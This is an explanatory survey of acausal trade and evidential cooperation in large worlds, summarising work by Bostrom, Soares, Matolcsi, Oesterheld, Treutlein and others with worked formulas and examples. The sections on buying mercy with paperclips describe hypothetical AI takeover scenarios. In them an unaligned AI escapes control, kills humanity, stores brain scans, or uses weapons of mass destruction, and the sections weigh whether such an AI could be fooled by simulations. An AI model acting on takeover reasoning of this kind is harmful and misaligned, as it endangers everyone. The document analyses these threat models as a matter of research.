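Bostrom's final argument for mixing several values in one AI doesn't depend on aliens. Suppose we believe that the world's value is proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, but don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we pick one meaning at random, we have a 50 percent chance of a world with no value. An AI that values both might design something that does both fairly well.

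Adding a neutral value to the mixture takes up at most a fraction of the resources. This is a small loss for resource-satiable values but a larger one for a theory such as hedonistic utilitarianism, on which one more happy mind adds as much value when ten billion already exist as when ten do. Bostrom thinks there is still a case for mixing here, though a weaker one, because one structure can sometimes serve two values at once. He would leave out anything that might be evil or hostile to humans.

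### Buying mercy with paperclips

An AI that escapes its makers' control probably won't want cookies. Later writers asked whether distant friends of humanity could persuade an ordinary paperclip maximiser to spare us. This would take far more resources, because the AI would want paperclips in return. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argued that people should not count on it.

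Soares, who had helped develop FDT, was answering people who thought that agents following such theories are friendly by nature. An FDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if somebody fills the opaque box regardless of what the agent will do. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser cooperates only when this gets it more paperclips, so somebody has to give up resources in exchange. Friendly civilisations elsewhere would achieve more with the same resources by supporting life in places where the local AI is already friendly. They would also have many other uses for those resources, and Soares asks why they should choose us "rather than giant gold obelisks".

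Soares thought it more plausible that the AI would scan human brains before killing everyone, keep the scans, and sell them to aliens it met at the edge of its territory, which would be an ordinary sale. A commenter objected that much of his case was against an AI giving up half the universe, when the real question was whether it would give up a millionth or a trillionth. This is a fair criticism, although Soares also considered whether it would give up a single star, and thought even that was too much to hope for.

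Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles much of the universe, some people should run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would give it ten real planets if it commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it should spare us too.

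Matolcsi regards this as essentially acausal trade between worlds where humanity keeps control and worlds where it doesn't. The title is a joke, since the AI gains from the deal, while the people who give up ten planets to save one lose resources. A strict total utilitarian would refuse, but Matolcsi wants his friends and their children to live, and would gladly give up a few planets out of billions of galaxies for that.

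### How rare the survivors can be

Suppose humanity keeps control in a share *w* of the branches of reality, by weight. The AI gives up one planet in the branches it controls by sparing Earth and gains ten in the branches humanity controls, so it should accept if 10*w* is greater than 1 − *w*, or if *w* is more than about 9 percent. The survivors have to offer more if *w* is lower. If *w* is one in a million, they need to offer about a million planets, which is still a minute part of 20 billion galaxies.

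In reply to an earlier form of this idea, Soares had argued that *w* might be far smaller. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success need not think it succeeds in 20 percent of branches, because facts nobody knows yet may already have settled the outcome in nearly all of them. If success required 75 further coincidences, each with even odds, *w* would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Everything the survivors owned would then barely be enough to trade for one star.

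Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was much too pessimistic. Chance events affect who is born and who falls ill. If a single able researcher reduces the risk by even one part in ten billion, a few such events change the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences could change a great deal over fifty years, though perhaps not over the last few years. But branches that separated from ours long ago contain different people, who have less reason to care about us and many more lost civilisations to rescue.

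The number of simulations matters less than Matolcsi's offer suggests. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its earlier self that it can safely ignore the humans. In his view, an AI should consider only how likely it was to win and how much the survivors would give it in return. Matolcsi largely accepted this for an ideal reasoner, but he kept the simulations in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason ideally.

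### Picking out one civilisation

The survivors also have to give resources to the right AI. One AI might want paperclips and another obelisks, and the survivors don't know which AI killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answered that they could pick an AI at random from those that people might have built. If 1 percent of the AIs that take over want obelisks, 1 percent of the resources given go to obelisk-makers, and the trade is as good for each kind of AI as it would be if there were only one kind.

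This works if the survivors know the true proportions, and Soares doubted that they could. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was once squeezed into one corner. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of the particles now, but hardly any such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. The survivors might likewise imagine endless plausible civilisations that never existed and spend nearly all their resources on them. Each doubling of the possibilities they must cover halves what they can offer for us. Soares guessed that they might be left with 50 doublings too many. If only one branch in a billion survives, that adds about 30 more, and 80 halvings leave too little to trade for a star.

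Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which worlds physics produces either, so it can't dismiss the offer on the grounds that the simulators have probably imagined the wrong ones. He proposed a bet, with judges to decide who was right, but Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. Soares accepted that AIs as a whole would control more if they took the deal, as long as they couldn't tell real worlds from simulated ones. He also agreed that survivors need not imagine anything if they find a planet in their own territory where life has evolved and is about to launch a dangerous AI.

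Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, since a perfect reasoner might tell that no simulator would have produced its exact world. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence could be hard, but by then he thought it made little difference, because survivors close enough to watch the planet can introduce themselves and offer the AI a star in exchange for its makers, or stored copies of them. The trade he still found credible was therefore mostly trade with neighbours, which needs no acausal influence.

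He also expected many of the buyers to have their own reasons for buying, so people who woke up under alien control might find their situation strange rather than pleasant. Matolcsi had tried to rule this out by offering ten planets for leaving people alive and free on Earth, but no more than two for running copies of their minds.

### A pool of endangered civilisations

Greenblatt thought the help could come from other species as well as from other versions of humanity. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he guessed conservatively that evolved life controls 1 percent of all resources and would spend a millionth of that share on saving others from being killed, which is one hundred-millionth of the total.

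He described the arrangement as insurance. Suppose three planets each face an independent 50 percent risk of an AI takeover, and their inhabitants would each give up a thousandth of their future wealth to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that escapes will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. Everyone then survives unless all three planets fail, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50 percent to 87.5 percent. UDT supports paying afterwards, as it does in the counterfactual mugging, because the policy looked best before anyone knew which planets would need help.

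Soares objected that healthy people don't share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. A civilisation competent enough to survive could probably work this out before joining and find better partners. The risks may not be independent either. If building a safe AI is too hard for species at our level, every civilisation in the pool would fail. Greenblatt replied that even in the worst tenth of cases, he would expect more than one in a thousand such civilisations to survive, which would be enough to insure the rest. Neither had any evidence about other civilisations to test their claims.

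### What sparing Earth would cost

By leaving the Earth habitable, the AI might lose much more than one planet. If the fastest way to expand is to turn the whole Earth into a factory, sparing it causes a delay, and galaxies move out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi used Ord's figures to estimate this loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe per year. If alien civilisations are also expanding towards us, he thought a year's delay might lose up to one part in a hundred million. Greenblatt's conservative guess would provide the same amount, so on these figures it would make up for only one year's delay. Matolcsi hoped that a careful AI would want time to think before launching anything, or would build its factories on Mars.

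The survivors may also decide not to keep the promise. Wei Dai doubted that anyone alive now could bind their successors, and compared this to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. He later weakened his own pledge so that it applies only if nobody finds a serious new objection.

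Even if the trade works, it is a poor defence against the takeover itself. An AI racing human opponents or rival AIs might use weapons of mass destruction if doing so made it more likely to win. Matolcsi would deduct from the ten planets for every person killed, but he concedes that the deduction would be trivial to an AI with the rest of the universe at stake.

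## Cooperation with similar agents across a large universe (2017)

Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that people can already cooperate with distant civilisations. Acausal trade looks like a task for superintelligent AIs because people can't predict distant minds in any detail, but Oesterheld argued that similarity can replace prediction. If someone here helps with what distant agents value, that is evidence that agents who think like her do the same elsewhere, and some of them will be helping with what she values. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, after Hofstadter's term, and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

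In the paper's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where you live. You can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to you, or set up a society of happy people who make art and do science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who care about more than suffering. Elsewhere, an agent who cares most about art and interesting lives has already made her world about as interesting as it can be. It still contains wars, loneliness and blood sports, which she could end without giving up much. If she reasons as you do, your decision to set up the society is evidence that she will end them.

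### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The world is large enough to contain a great many agents out of one another's reach.
2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do, although they have different values.
3. They care about what happens here, and we care about what happens where they are.
4. Each side can serve the other's values at a lower cost to itself than the benefit to the other.
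5. Serving their values is therefore evidence that they serve ours, and it is worth doing if the evidence is strong enough.

The main reasons to believe in a large world come from cosmology, but Oesterheld adds a practical reason to act as if the world is large. Someone who thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that other civilisations exist should act mostly as if they do, because her choices matter far more in that case. This depends on her values. If she wants to raise the average welfare of everyone who exists, she can do more in a small world, because each person makes up more of the average.

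If an infinite world already contains an infinite amount of happiness, adding more doesn't increase the total, so no act seems better than any other. This problem affects anyone who wants to improve the universe as a whole, whether or not they believe in acausal influence. Oesterheld has no solution, but he expects that a solution would preserve most conclusions about finite worlds.

The argument depends on agents who decide as we do but have different values, because agents with our values would mostly do what we want anyway. Oesterheld argues that decision theories concern how to pursue any goals, so agents with very different goals can follow the same one. For instance, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that decisions involve more than physical effects but have quite different values. Twenty sadists playing a game like Hofstadter's, with hours of torturing people as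 the prize instead of dollars, would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. This shows that agents with different values could decide alike, but not how often they do. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values.

The distant agents must also want something that people here can affect. An agent whose ethics consisted only of rules for its own conduct would gain nothing from anyone's help. Few people are like that, since most who refuse to lie or kill also want others to lie and kill less.

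Finally, both agents must have something to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. If steel makes either item equally well, every ton the queen turns into staples loses her as much as it gives the king, so they have no reason to cooperate. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want each interesting theorem to be known somewhere in the universe. We could do little for them, because they would discover almost anything we could prove. He thinks such cases are unusual, because most resources suit one goal better than another and one project can often serve several goals. For example, the members of a society can be both happy and virtuous.

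### Benefit, correlation and cost

Suppose each of two agents can keep a resource that is worth *c* to its holder, or use it to give the other a benefit of *B*. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent helps if you help, and *q* the probability that it helps if you don't. Under EDT, helping is worth *pB* and keeping the resource is worth *qB* + *c*. You should therefore help when

*B* × (*p* − *q*) > *c*

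or, in words, when the benefit times the correlation exceeds the cost.

For example, a civilisation might have a spare planet that is worth 1 to its own values but 12 to a distant agent's, while the distant agent has a planet that is worth 1 to itself and 12 to the civilisation. The civilisation should help if the distant agent's probability of helping is more than 1/12, or about 8.3 percentage points, higher when the civilisation helps than when it doesn't. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, helping is worth 0.30 × 12, or 3.6, and keeping the planet is worth 0.20 × 12 + 1, or 3.4. If the first probability were only 0.25, helping would be worth 3, and the civilisation should keep its planet.

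Cooperating in the standard prisoner's dilemma requires a correlation of more than a third, because the benefit there is much smaller relative to what the agent gives up. An agent that follows CDT never helps, however large the benefit.

Most pairs of strangers probably have a correlation far below 1/12, and Oesterheld relies on the large number of agents to make up for this. If 99.99 percent of all agents have no correlation with us, but a billion others are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, we can expect 10 million more cooperators by cooperating. Oesterheld argues that this is usually not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a huge reward outweighs its tiny probability. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, you can be almost certain that the box contains some blue ones. The comparison holds only if the agents'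 choices are fairly independent. If either all of them or none of them would follow us, cooperating is a bet on a small chance of a huge reward.

Numbers alone don't settle the matter, because a larger universe also contains more agents who share your values. Your choice is evidence about them too, and if they give their resources away, your values lose. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, illustrate this with a model of a million agents, 10,000 of whom, including you, share your values. Each can spend $1 on its own values or have $3 divided equally among everybody's. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points. The table gives the money you can expect your values to receive as a result of your choice:

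| Source | If you keep your $1 | If you share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | nothing | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Sharing is better even though no single correlation exceeds 0.2 points, and it would remain slightly better even if every correlation were ten times weaker. With this many agents, the result depends mainly on the ratio of your correlation with agents who have other values to your correlation with agents who share yours. Sharing stops being worthwhile once that ratio falls below about a third.

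### Agents who care only about their own region

This argument gives an agent with purely local values no reason to cooperate. Tom, who cares only about hungry people on Earth, might accept that helping a distant civilisation would be evidence that agents like him are ending famines elsewhere in the universe. But he would give something up and get nothing he wants, so *B* in the formula is zero for him.

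Oesterheld accepts this and makes concern for distant regions a condition of taking part. He also sees no point in helping agents with purely local values. His example is the Namuhs, an imaginary species whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. They are excellent at decision theory but care only about other Namuhs, so nothing anyone did here would matter to them, however closely their reasoning resembled ours.

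Many agents will fall between Tom and Miriam, whose values are universe-wide. If an agent counts a distant benefit at a fifth of its full value, the 12 in the example becomes 2.4, and the correlation must be more than about 42 percentage points. Oesterheld notes that most people would save a child from a nearby pond but give little to charities abroad, so they seem to care somewhat about distant strangers. It is harder to say how much they care about strangers in other galaxies.

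Tom might still have a reason to cooperate with agents who can affect him. The writer Paul Almond suggested that a civilisation could run simulations and treat the inhabitants kindly, and that doing so would be evidence that other civilisations do the same. If Tom may be living in a simulation, this evidence is good news about his own surroundings.

People who follow CDT may care about the whole universe and still deny that evidence of this kind is a reason to act. Oesterheld thinks that even they could accept a weaker version of the argument if the many-worlds interpretation is true. Someone who commits to cooperating today physically affects all her future selves in the branches that split off afterwards, so under CDT she has a reason to commit. This weaker argument would not extend to civilisations that were always out of her reach.

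### Help that nobody returns

The agents you help don't have to be the ones who help you. In one of Oesterheld's games, six people sit in a circle, and each can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to her. But if all six make the same choice, each gets $5 if they give and only $2 if they keep. If their choices are less closely linked, a player should give when the correlation between her choice and the previous person's is more than 2/5, regardless of the size of the circle. By contrast, if the players relied on rewarding one another over many rounds, one unreliable player could end the cooperation.

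Luca, another of his characters, believes that computation alone can't produce consciousness, so he doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate in full. Beings in those universes might reason about decisions as he does and care about what happens in ours. They can do nothing that Luca wants, but if he serves their values, this is evidence that other agents serve his, including agents he cannot help or has never thought of.

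This cooperation can fail when agents know too much about their positions. Suppose the players stand in a line instead of a circle, so that nobody can give to the first. If they don't know where they are, each probably has someone before her and should give. If they do know, the first player gains nothing by giving, so she keeps her $2. The second can work this out and keeps hers too, and so on down the line. Players who follow UDT would all give, because that policy looked best before they learned their places. Oesterheld applies this to a civilisation that discovers a much weaker one and could easily take its resources. As long as it may not be the strongest in the universe, it has a reason to behave as it would like stronger ones to behave.

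The benefit comes from correlation rather than from other agents' reactions, so agents don't need to observe each other. This also removes the usual incentive to cheat. In ordinary life, people can gain by seeming more helpful than they are, but here an agent's half-hearted effort is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are making half-hearted efforts too. A player called Dennis also can't gain from the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for herself.

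Finding out what other agents will do can even be harmful. Oesterheld imagines a game by post in which each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. Suppose you are one of the players, and a postal worker who is very good at predicting the answers tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice now tells you almost nothing more about theirs, so you may as well defect. The same is true if he tells you that the others will cooperate. If he tells every player what the others will do, they all reason this way, and each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would have got if all had cooperated.

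Oesterheld cites a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that fits this pattern. Players in a prisoner's dilemma defected 97 percent of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84 percent when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when told nothing. The players may have treated their own choices as evidence of what the other player would do, but the usual explanation is that they were reasoning badly, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind. He thinks superrationality seldom matters between people on Earth, who know a lot about each other and can usually cooperate by ordinary means.

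### How ECL differs from acausal trade

Acausal trade is conditional, and the parties usually have to model each other. Nguyen and Aldred explain in a companion Q&A that in ECL, an agent learns from its own choice what similar agents are likely to do. Nobody makes an offer or sets a condition. On this account, Armstrong's example of Clippy and Stapley is close to ECL, since each relies on being like the other, whereas FairBot's search for a proof belongs with acausal trade.

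Trade and ECL also require different kinds of knowledge. A trader wants to know as much as possible about its partner, to be sure the partner will deliver. In ECL, an agent gains from knowing what others value, but it may lose by finding out what they will choose, as the players did in the game by post. It also doesn't need to confirm any particular partner's behaviour, so people can attempt ECL without the computing power to simulate anyone.

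Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents are similar enough that they don't have to model each other. A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's answers thought the two might be hard to separate in practice. Suppose another agent is just like you, except that you are considering ECL and it isn't. That difference may be enough to destroy the correlation. You therefore have to work out whether the correlation survives your own reasoning about it, which could look much like modelling the other agent. Nguyen admitted being confused about the exact relationship but pointed out that ECL does not, in principle, require the other party to predict anything, so it could work even with a rock if your choice were somehow evidence about when the rock would fall.

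### Who takes part, and what they value

Our choices are evidence only about the choices of agents who reason in this way, so Oesterheld would help only them. Every cooperator can accept this restriction because it excludes none of them. Narrower restrictions are risky because if we looked for an excuse to leave out cooperators who can't help us, this would be evidence that others were doing the same to us.

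Young children, animals and philosophers who accept CDT don't count as cooperators, so ECL is no substitute for morality. Their welfare still matters under ECL if cooperators care about it, as Oesterheld does. Nobody can tell exactly who the cooperators are, so much of the help will go to free riders. The argument still holds as long as enough cooperators benefit too.

Oesterheld sees two ways to find out what cooperators want. People can study human values, especially those of humans who accept arguments like his, and they can ask which values biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce anywhere. The relevant preferences are those an agent has about places it will never see, which may differ from what it wants at home. Similarly, someone who supports legalising cannabis may still be unhappy if her best friend starts smoking it.

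There is little evidence so far about what other cooperators value. In a 2013 study by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, participants imagined how various changes would affect society in 2050. They reliably supported changes they thought would make people more caring and moral, while expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered much less. But the study was about future humans, and participants may have valued kindness because they thought it would make people happier. Members of LessWrong choose one box in Newcomb's problem about ten times as often as two, so their values might offer a clue to those of other cooperators. However, early adopters of a strange idea are often unusual, as computer users in 1970 were.

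Even a good guess at other agents' values might fail. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission could ruin the result. For example, a mind that understood everything people value except variety might replay one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld replies that ECL doesn't require anyone to identify the values of a particular species. If the values of evolved agents cover a broad range with few gaps, a guess that misses one civilisation's values will probably be close to another's. If they form small, widely separated clusters, a slightly wrong guess may help nobody. He does not know which is the case.

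Oesterheld disagrees with people who conclude that we should simply pursue our own values because those are the only ones we are sure of. He argues that we don't know how common our own values are either. Whatever someone values, other people on Earth hold different values that are about as widespread, and that person has no special reason to think their own are more common elsewhere.

We may also be too quick to assume that distant agents would agree with us if they thought harder. Oesterheld suspects that many nature lovers would want to intervene in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But he would not want nature lovers to assume that he would adopt their view after spending enough time among beautiful landscapes.

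### A compromise among values

If all cooperators help one another, each needs a way to weigh their many goals. Oesterheld proposes that they all adopt the same compromise utility function:

*U** = λ₁*U*₁ + λ₂*U*₂ + … + λₙ*U*ₙ

Each *U* on the right is one cooperator's utility function, and each λ is that function's weight. This form follows from a theorem based on the work of the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum.

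A weighted sum is convenient for agents who can't communicate. If each cooperator's utility is a sum over separate regions, the compromise is too, so each agent can do its part without knowing what the others are doing. Some values don't add up across regions. An agent who wants at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second proof, so its helpers would have to divide up the work without communicating.

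An agent that gives its own values extra weight should expect others to do the same. Suppose two agents can each take 10 for themselves or give the other 11. If each counts its own gains at 1.2 times their value, taking 10 counts as 12, so both take 10, although each would have received 11 if both had given. Oesterheld therefore favours impartial weights, though he has no general proof that they are best.

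Utility has no natural scale, so it is unclear which weights are impartial. Multiplying all an agent's utilities by 100 leaves its behaviour unchanged but gives it a hundred times as much influence over the sum. Setting every agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1 would provide a common scale, but weighting agents equally on that scale can leave some with no reason to join. A millionaire who did this with a beggar might devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get very little back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from cooperating. He leaves open how to measure that gain, a question taken up in later work on dividing the benefits.

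Agents may also regret a compromise once they learn more. Suppose a distant machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cake, with equal probability. Ana values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and Ben the reverse. Each can then take one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. If they agree in advance that whoever likes the flavour more gets everything, each expects ½ × 2 × 2.2 = 2.2, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own. If the machine then makes vanilla, Ana has to give up her cake and gets nothing in return. She still does better on average if she is the kind of agent who keeps to the agreement, as in the counterfactual mugging. Oesterheld therefore wants cooperators to fix the weights that the compromise gives to each agent's values before they find out whom those weights favour.

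### Acting on the argument now

Oesterheld doesn't think anyone can yet work out what ECL implies for disputes such as those over abortion or the death penalty. He mostly recommends habits and institutions that would suit a wide range of cooperators.

One implication is moral pluralism. People who think hard about ethics often settle on a single theory, but the compromise among cooperating agents includes many values. Oesterheld, who is mainly a utilitarian, therefore concludes that even utilitarians should give weight to other concerns. He would put more effort into widely shared values, such as concern for others' welfare, than into loyalty to a particular nation or religion. Cooperators should also avoid working against each other's values. If someone who cares unusually strongly about suffering tries to move her society toward that view, this is evidence that agents elsewhere who care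 less about suffering are trying to move theirs away from it.

He also recommends encouraging moral reflection, since most agents would probably rather have others act on their considered values than on their first impressions. He is less sure of this advice, because people may favour debate only when they expect to win it, and arguments can push opponents further apart.

ECL can also give someone a reason to help settle other people's conflicts. Suppose two groups face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If both groups' values are equally common among distant cooperators, a bystander can add up the payoffs. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she should encourage both to cooperate even if she cares about neither group.

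Oesterheld would leave much of the rest to wiser successors. People can make it more likely that future superintelligent AIs reason well about decision theory, and let those AIs work out who the cooperators are and what they want. An AI that found the compromise itself could correct our mistakes, and could stop spending resources on the compromise if it discovered that nobody else exists. He thought working on this might be among the most effective ways to do good.

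The AIs' initial goals would still matter, since each agent's values help determine the compromise. If every civilisation built an AI that wanted only paperclips, the AIs might all cooperate perfectly and fill the universe with paperclips. Oesterheld wasn't certain of this, and wondered whether such AIs might still give some weight to the values of their makers, who once held all the power.

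## How much to give, and to whom (2018 to 2024)

An agent that accepts Oesterheld's argument should help others when the benefit times the correlation exceeds what it gives up. It still has to decide how much of its resources to give and whose values to serve, and it can't ask anyone. If two agents both cooperate but expect different terms, one of them may end up worse off than if it had never heard of the idea.

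In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) presented the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL, which he had begun in 2018. He treats ECL as a bargaining problem, although the agents don't negotiate. Each agent has to guess which terms the others will settle on, and terms that follow from a few plausible principles are a better guess than arbitrary ones.

### Terms for two agents

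In Treutlein's first example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob, in another region, has 5. Each can spend units on Alice's goals or on Bob's. A unit spent on Alice's goals is always worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns: *x* units spent on them in one region are worth √(2*x*) to him, so the first unit adds 1.41 and the fifth adds 0.33.

If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. If Alice instead spends one unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends two on hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 3.86, so both are better off. They can keep finding such improvements until the last unit spent on Bob's goals helps him as much in one region as in the other, which here happens when both spend the same amount on his goals.

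Treutlein proves a general version of this. Suppose each agent's utility is a sum of what the separate agents contribute, and agents can shift their resources smoothly between goals. If the agents maximise different weighted sums of everyone's utilities, they could always rearrange their efforts so that somebody gains and nobody loses. They should therefore all use the same weights, as Oesterheld had proposed, but this doesn't determine what the weights are. Alice and Bob both gain if each spends between 1.25 and 2.5 units on Bob's goals, but Alice prefers the low end of that range and Bob prefers the high end.

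Treutlein's candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, one of the methods that Ngo later suggested. Here the product to maximise is

(Alice's utility − 10) × (Bob's utility − 3.16)

This is largest when Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84. Bob spends 3.15 of his 5 units on Alice's goals, while she spends only 1.85 of her 10 on his.

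This solution has the advantages that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change the terms and that everyone gains. By contrast, Oesterheld had discussed rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance and then maximising the sum. Treutlein gives a case in which this makes one player give up 1 so that a second gains 3. The second player can do nothing in return, so the first would do better not to take part.

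He also prefers the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ngo's other suggestion. If two agents share one goal and a third has another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the benefit equally between the two goals, as if the first two agents were one. The Nash solution gives two thirds of the benefit to the shared goal.

Economists have also shown that when people bargain by taking turns to make offers, the result approaches the Nash solution as the risk of talks breaking down at each step approaches zero. Treutlein thinks other civilisations might discover the Nash solution early for such reasons. But he admits that human economists may favour it partly because it came first and John Nash was famous.

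### Agents of unknown type

Alice and Bob know each other's goals and resources, which distant agents don't. Treutlein therefore sorts agents into types, where a type consists of an agent's values and its opportunities to serve its own and others' values. An agent knows its own type and has probabilities for everyone else's. If there are *n* agents, the expected utility of an agent of type *t* is

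*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *P*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*)

where *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what one agent of type *t*′ does for the values of type *t*, and *P*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to any other agent's being of type *t*′. The formula assumes again that utilities add up across agents, which excludes anyone who cares about the average happiness of the universe. It also assumes that only an agent's type matters, and not which agent it is.

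When there are very many agents, the first term hardly matters. The loss from cooperating comes mostly through distant agents of the same type, as in the earlier model of a million agents. The same probabilities account for doubts about whether others reason this way, since a type that is unlikely to cooperate gets less weight.

For example, suppose half of all agents want gardens and half want music. Each agent has one unit of resources, and spending a share *s* of it on a goal is worth √*s* to those who want that goal. If all agents serve only their own goals, an agent who thinks any other agent is equally likely to want either can expect a value of 0.5 from each of them. If all agents spend half on each goal, it can expect √0.5, or about 0.71, which is 41 percent more.

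Agents may well think that others are mostly like themselves. If each gives only a 1 in 4 chance that another agent has the other goal, the Nash solution has each spend 10 percent on that goal, and the gain falls to 5 percent. This is Armstrong's double decrease again. Treutlein found that it depends on how quickly returns diminish. If every doubling of resources is worth the same, so that utility is the logarithm of the resources spent, the gains shrink more slowly. The last column applies his formula to agents with a billion units each, counting a single unit as worth nothing:

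| Chance that another agent has the other goal | Gain with square-root values | Gain with logarithmic values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1 in 4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6% | 9% |

Treutlein also assumes that all agents assign the same probabilities to the various types before learning their own type, and that they all know this. He considers this assumption unrealistic, at least for humans, and warns that the analysis might break down without it.

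### Expecting others to move too

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. When each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's choice, this means that everyone serves their own values. The equilibrium test holds everyone else's choices fixed, whereas an agent engaged in ECL takes its own choice as evidence about theirs.

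Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium assigns probabilities to combinations of everyone's choices, so that any choice an agent might make is at least as good for that agent as the alternatives, given what each would indicate about the others' choices. If everyone is certain to cooperate, defecting has zero probability, so it is unclear what it would indicate. The definition therefore approaches certainty through a series of beliefs that give every choice some small chance.

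In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally common types. An agent can keep its resources, which is worth 3 to each agent of its own type and nothing to the other type, or share them, which is worth 2 to each agent of either type. For simplicity, agents of the same type always act alike. Consider an agent with ten others, of whom it expects five to be of its own type. If it shares, it gets 2 from itself, 10 from those five and up to 10 from the rest. Let *p* be the probability that the other type shares if this agent shares, and *q* the probability if it keeps. Then

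sharing is worth 12 + 10*p*

keeping is worth 18 + 10*q*

The agent should share if the correlation, *p* − *q*, is greater than 0.6. If the two types are sure to match, sharing is worth 22 and keeping is worth 18. "Everyone shares" is then a dependency equilibrium, supported by the belief that everyone will almost certainly share and that, if they don't, everyone will keep. With only one other agent, sharing is worth at most 4 and keeping at least 4.5, so the agent should keep even if the types are perfectly correlated.

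Treutlein then extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that any definite plan is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Utilities don't have to add up across agents, but everyone must hold the same beliefs about what each choice indicates. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies if gains are measured from the outcome in which all agents serve their own values. Less equal deals also qualify if they leave nobody worse off than that outcome, as does not cooperating at all. The theorem therefore shows that agents can consistently expect one another to cooperate, but it gives them no reason to. Treutlein leaves open whether anyone is entitled to believe "if I choose the Nash solution, others will too".

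### Unequal partners

Agents in very different positions may not have matching choices. If Alice can build things and Bob can only send money, it isn't obvious which of his acts corresponds to hers. In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Finnveden suggested that the matching choice could be more abstract. Both agents can decide to look for a joint plan from which every participant expects to gain on fair terms, and then do their part.

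Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum. Under one plan, Alice gives Bob the $5 and Bob sends her $2.33. Each thinks that following the plan makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, and Bob 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, both about 17 cents. Any transfer from Bob between $2 and $2.50 would benefit both, but Finnveden thinks they would most naturally settle on equal gains.

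For the general case, let Alice be agent 1 and Bob agent 2. Her part of the plan loses her *l*₁ and gives him *g*₂, while his part loses him *l*₂ and gives her *g*₁. Let *c*₁₂ be how much more likely she thinks he is to do his part if she does hers, and *c*₂₁ the reverse. She gains if *c*₁₂ × *g*₁ exceeds *l*₁, and he gains if *c*₂₁ × *g*₂ exceeds *l*₂. If either can scale their part up or down, some deal benefits both exactly when

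*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁ × (*g*₁ × *g*₂) / (*l*₁ × *l*₂) > 1

In the example this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 5, or 1.25.

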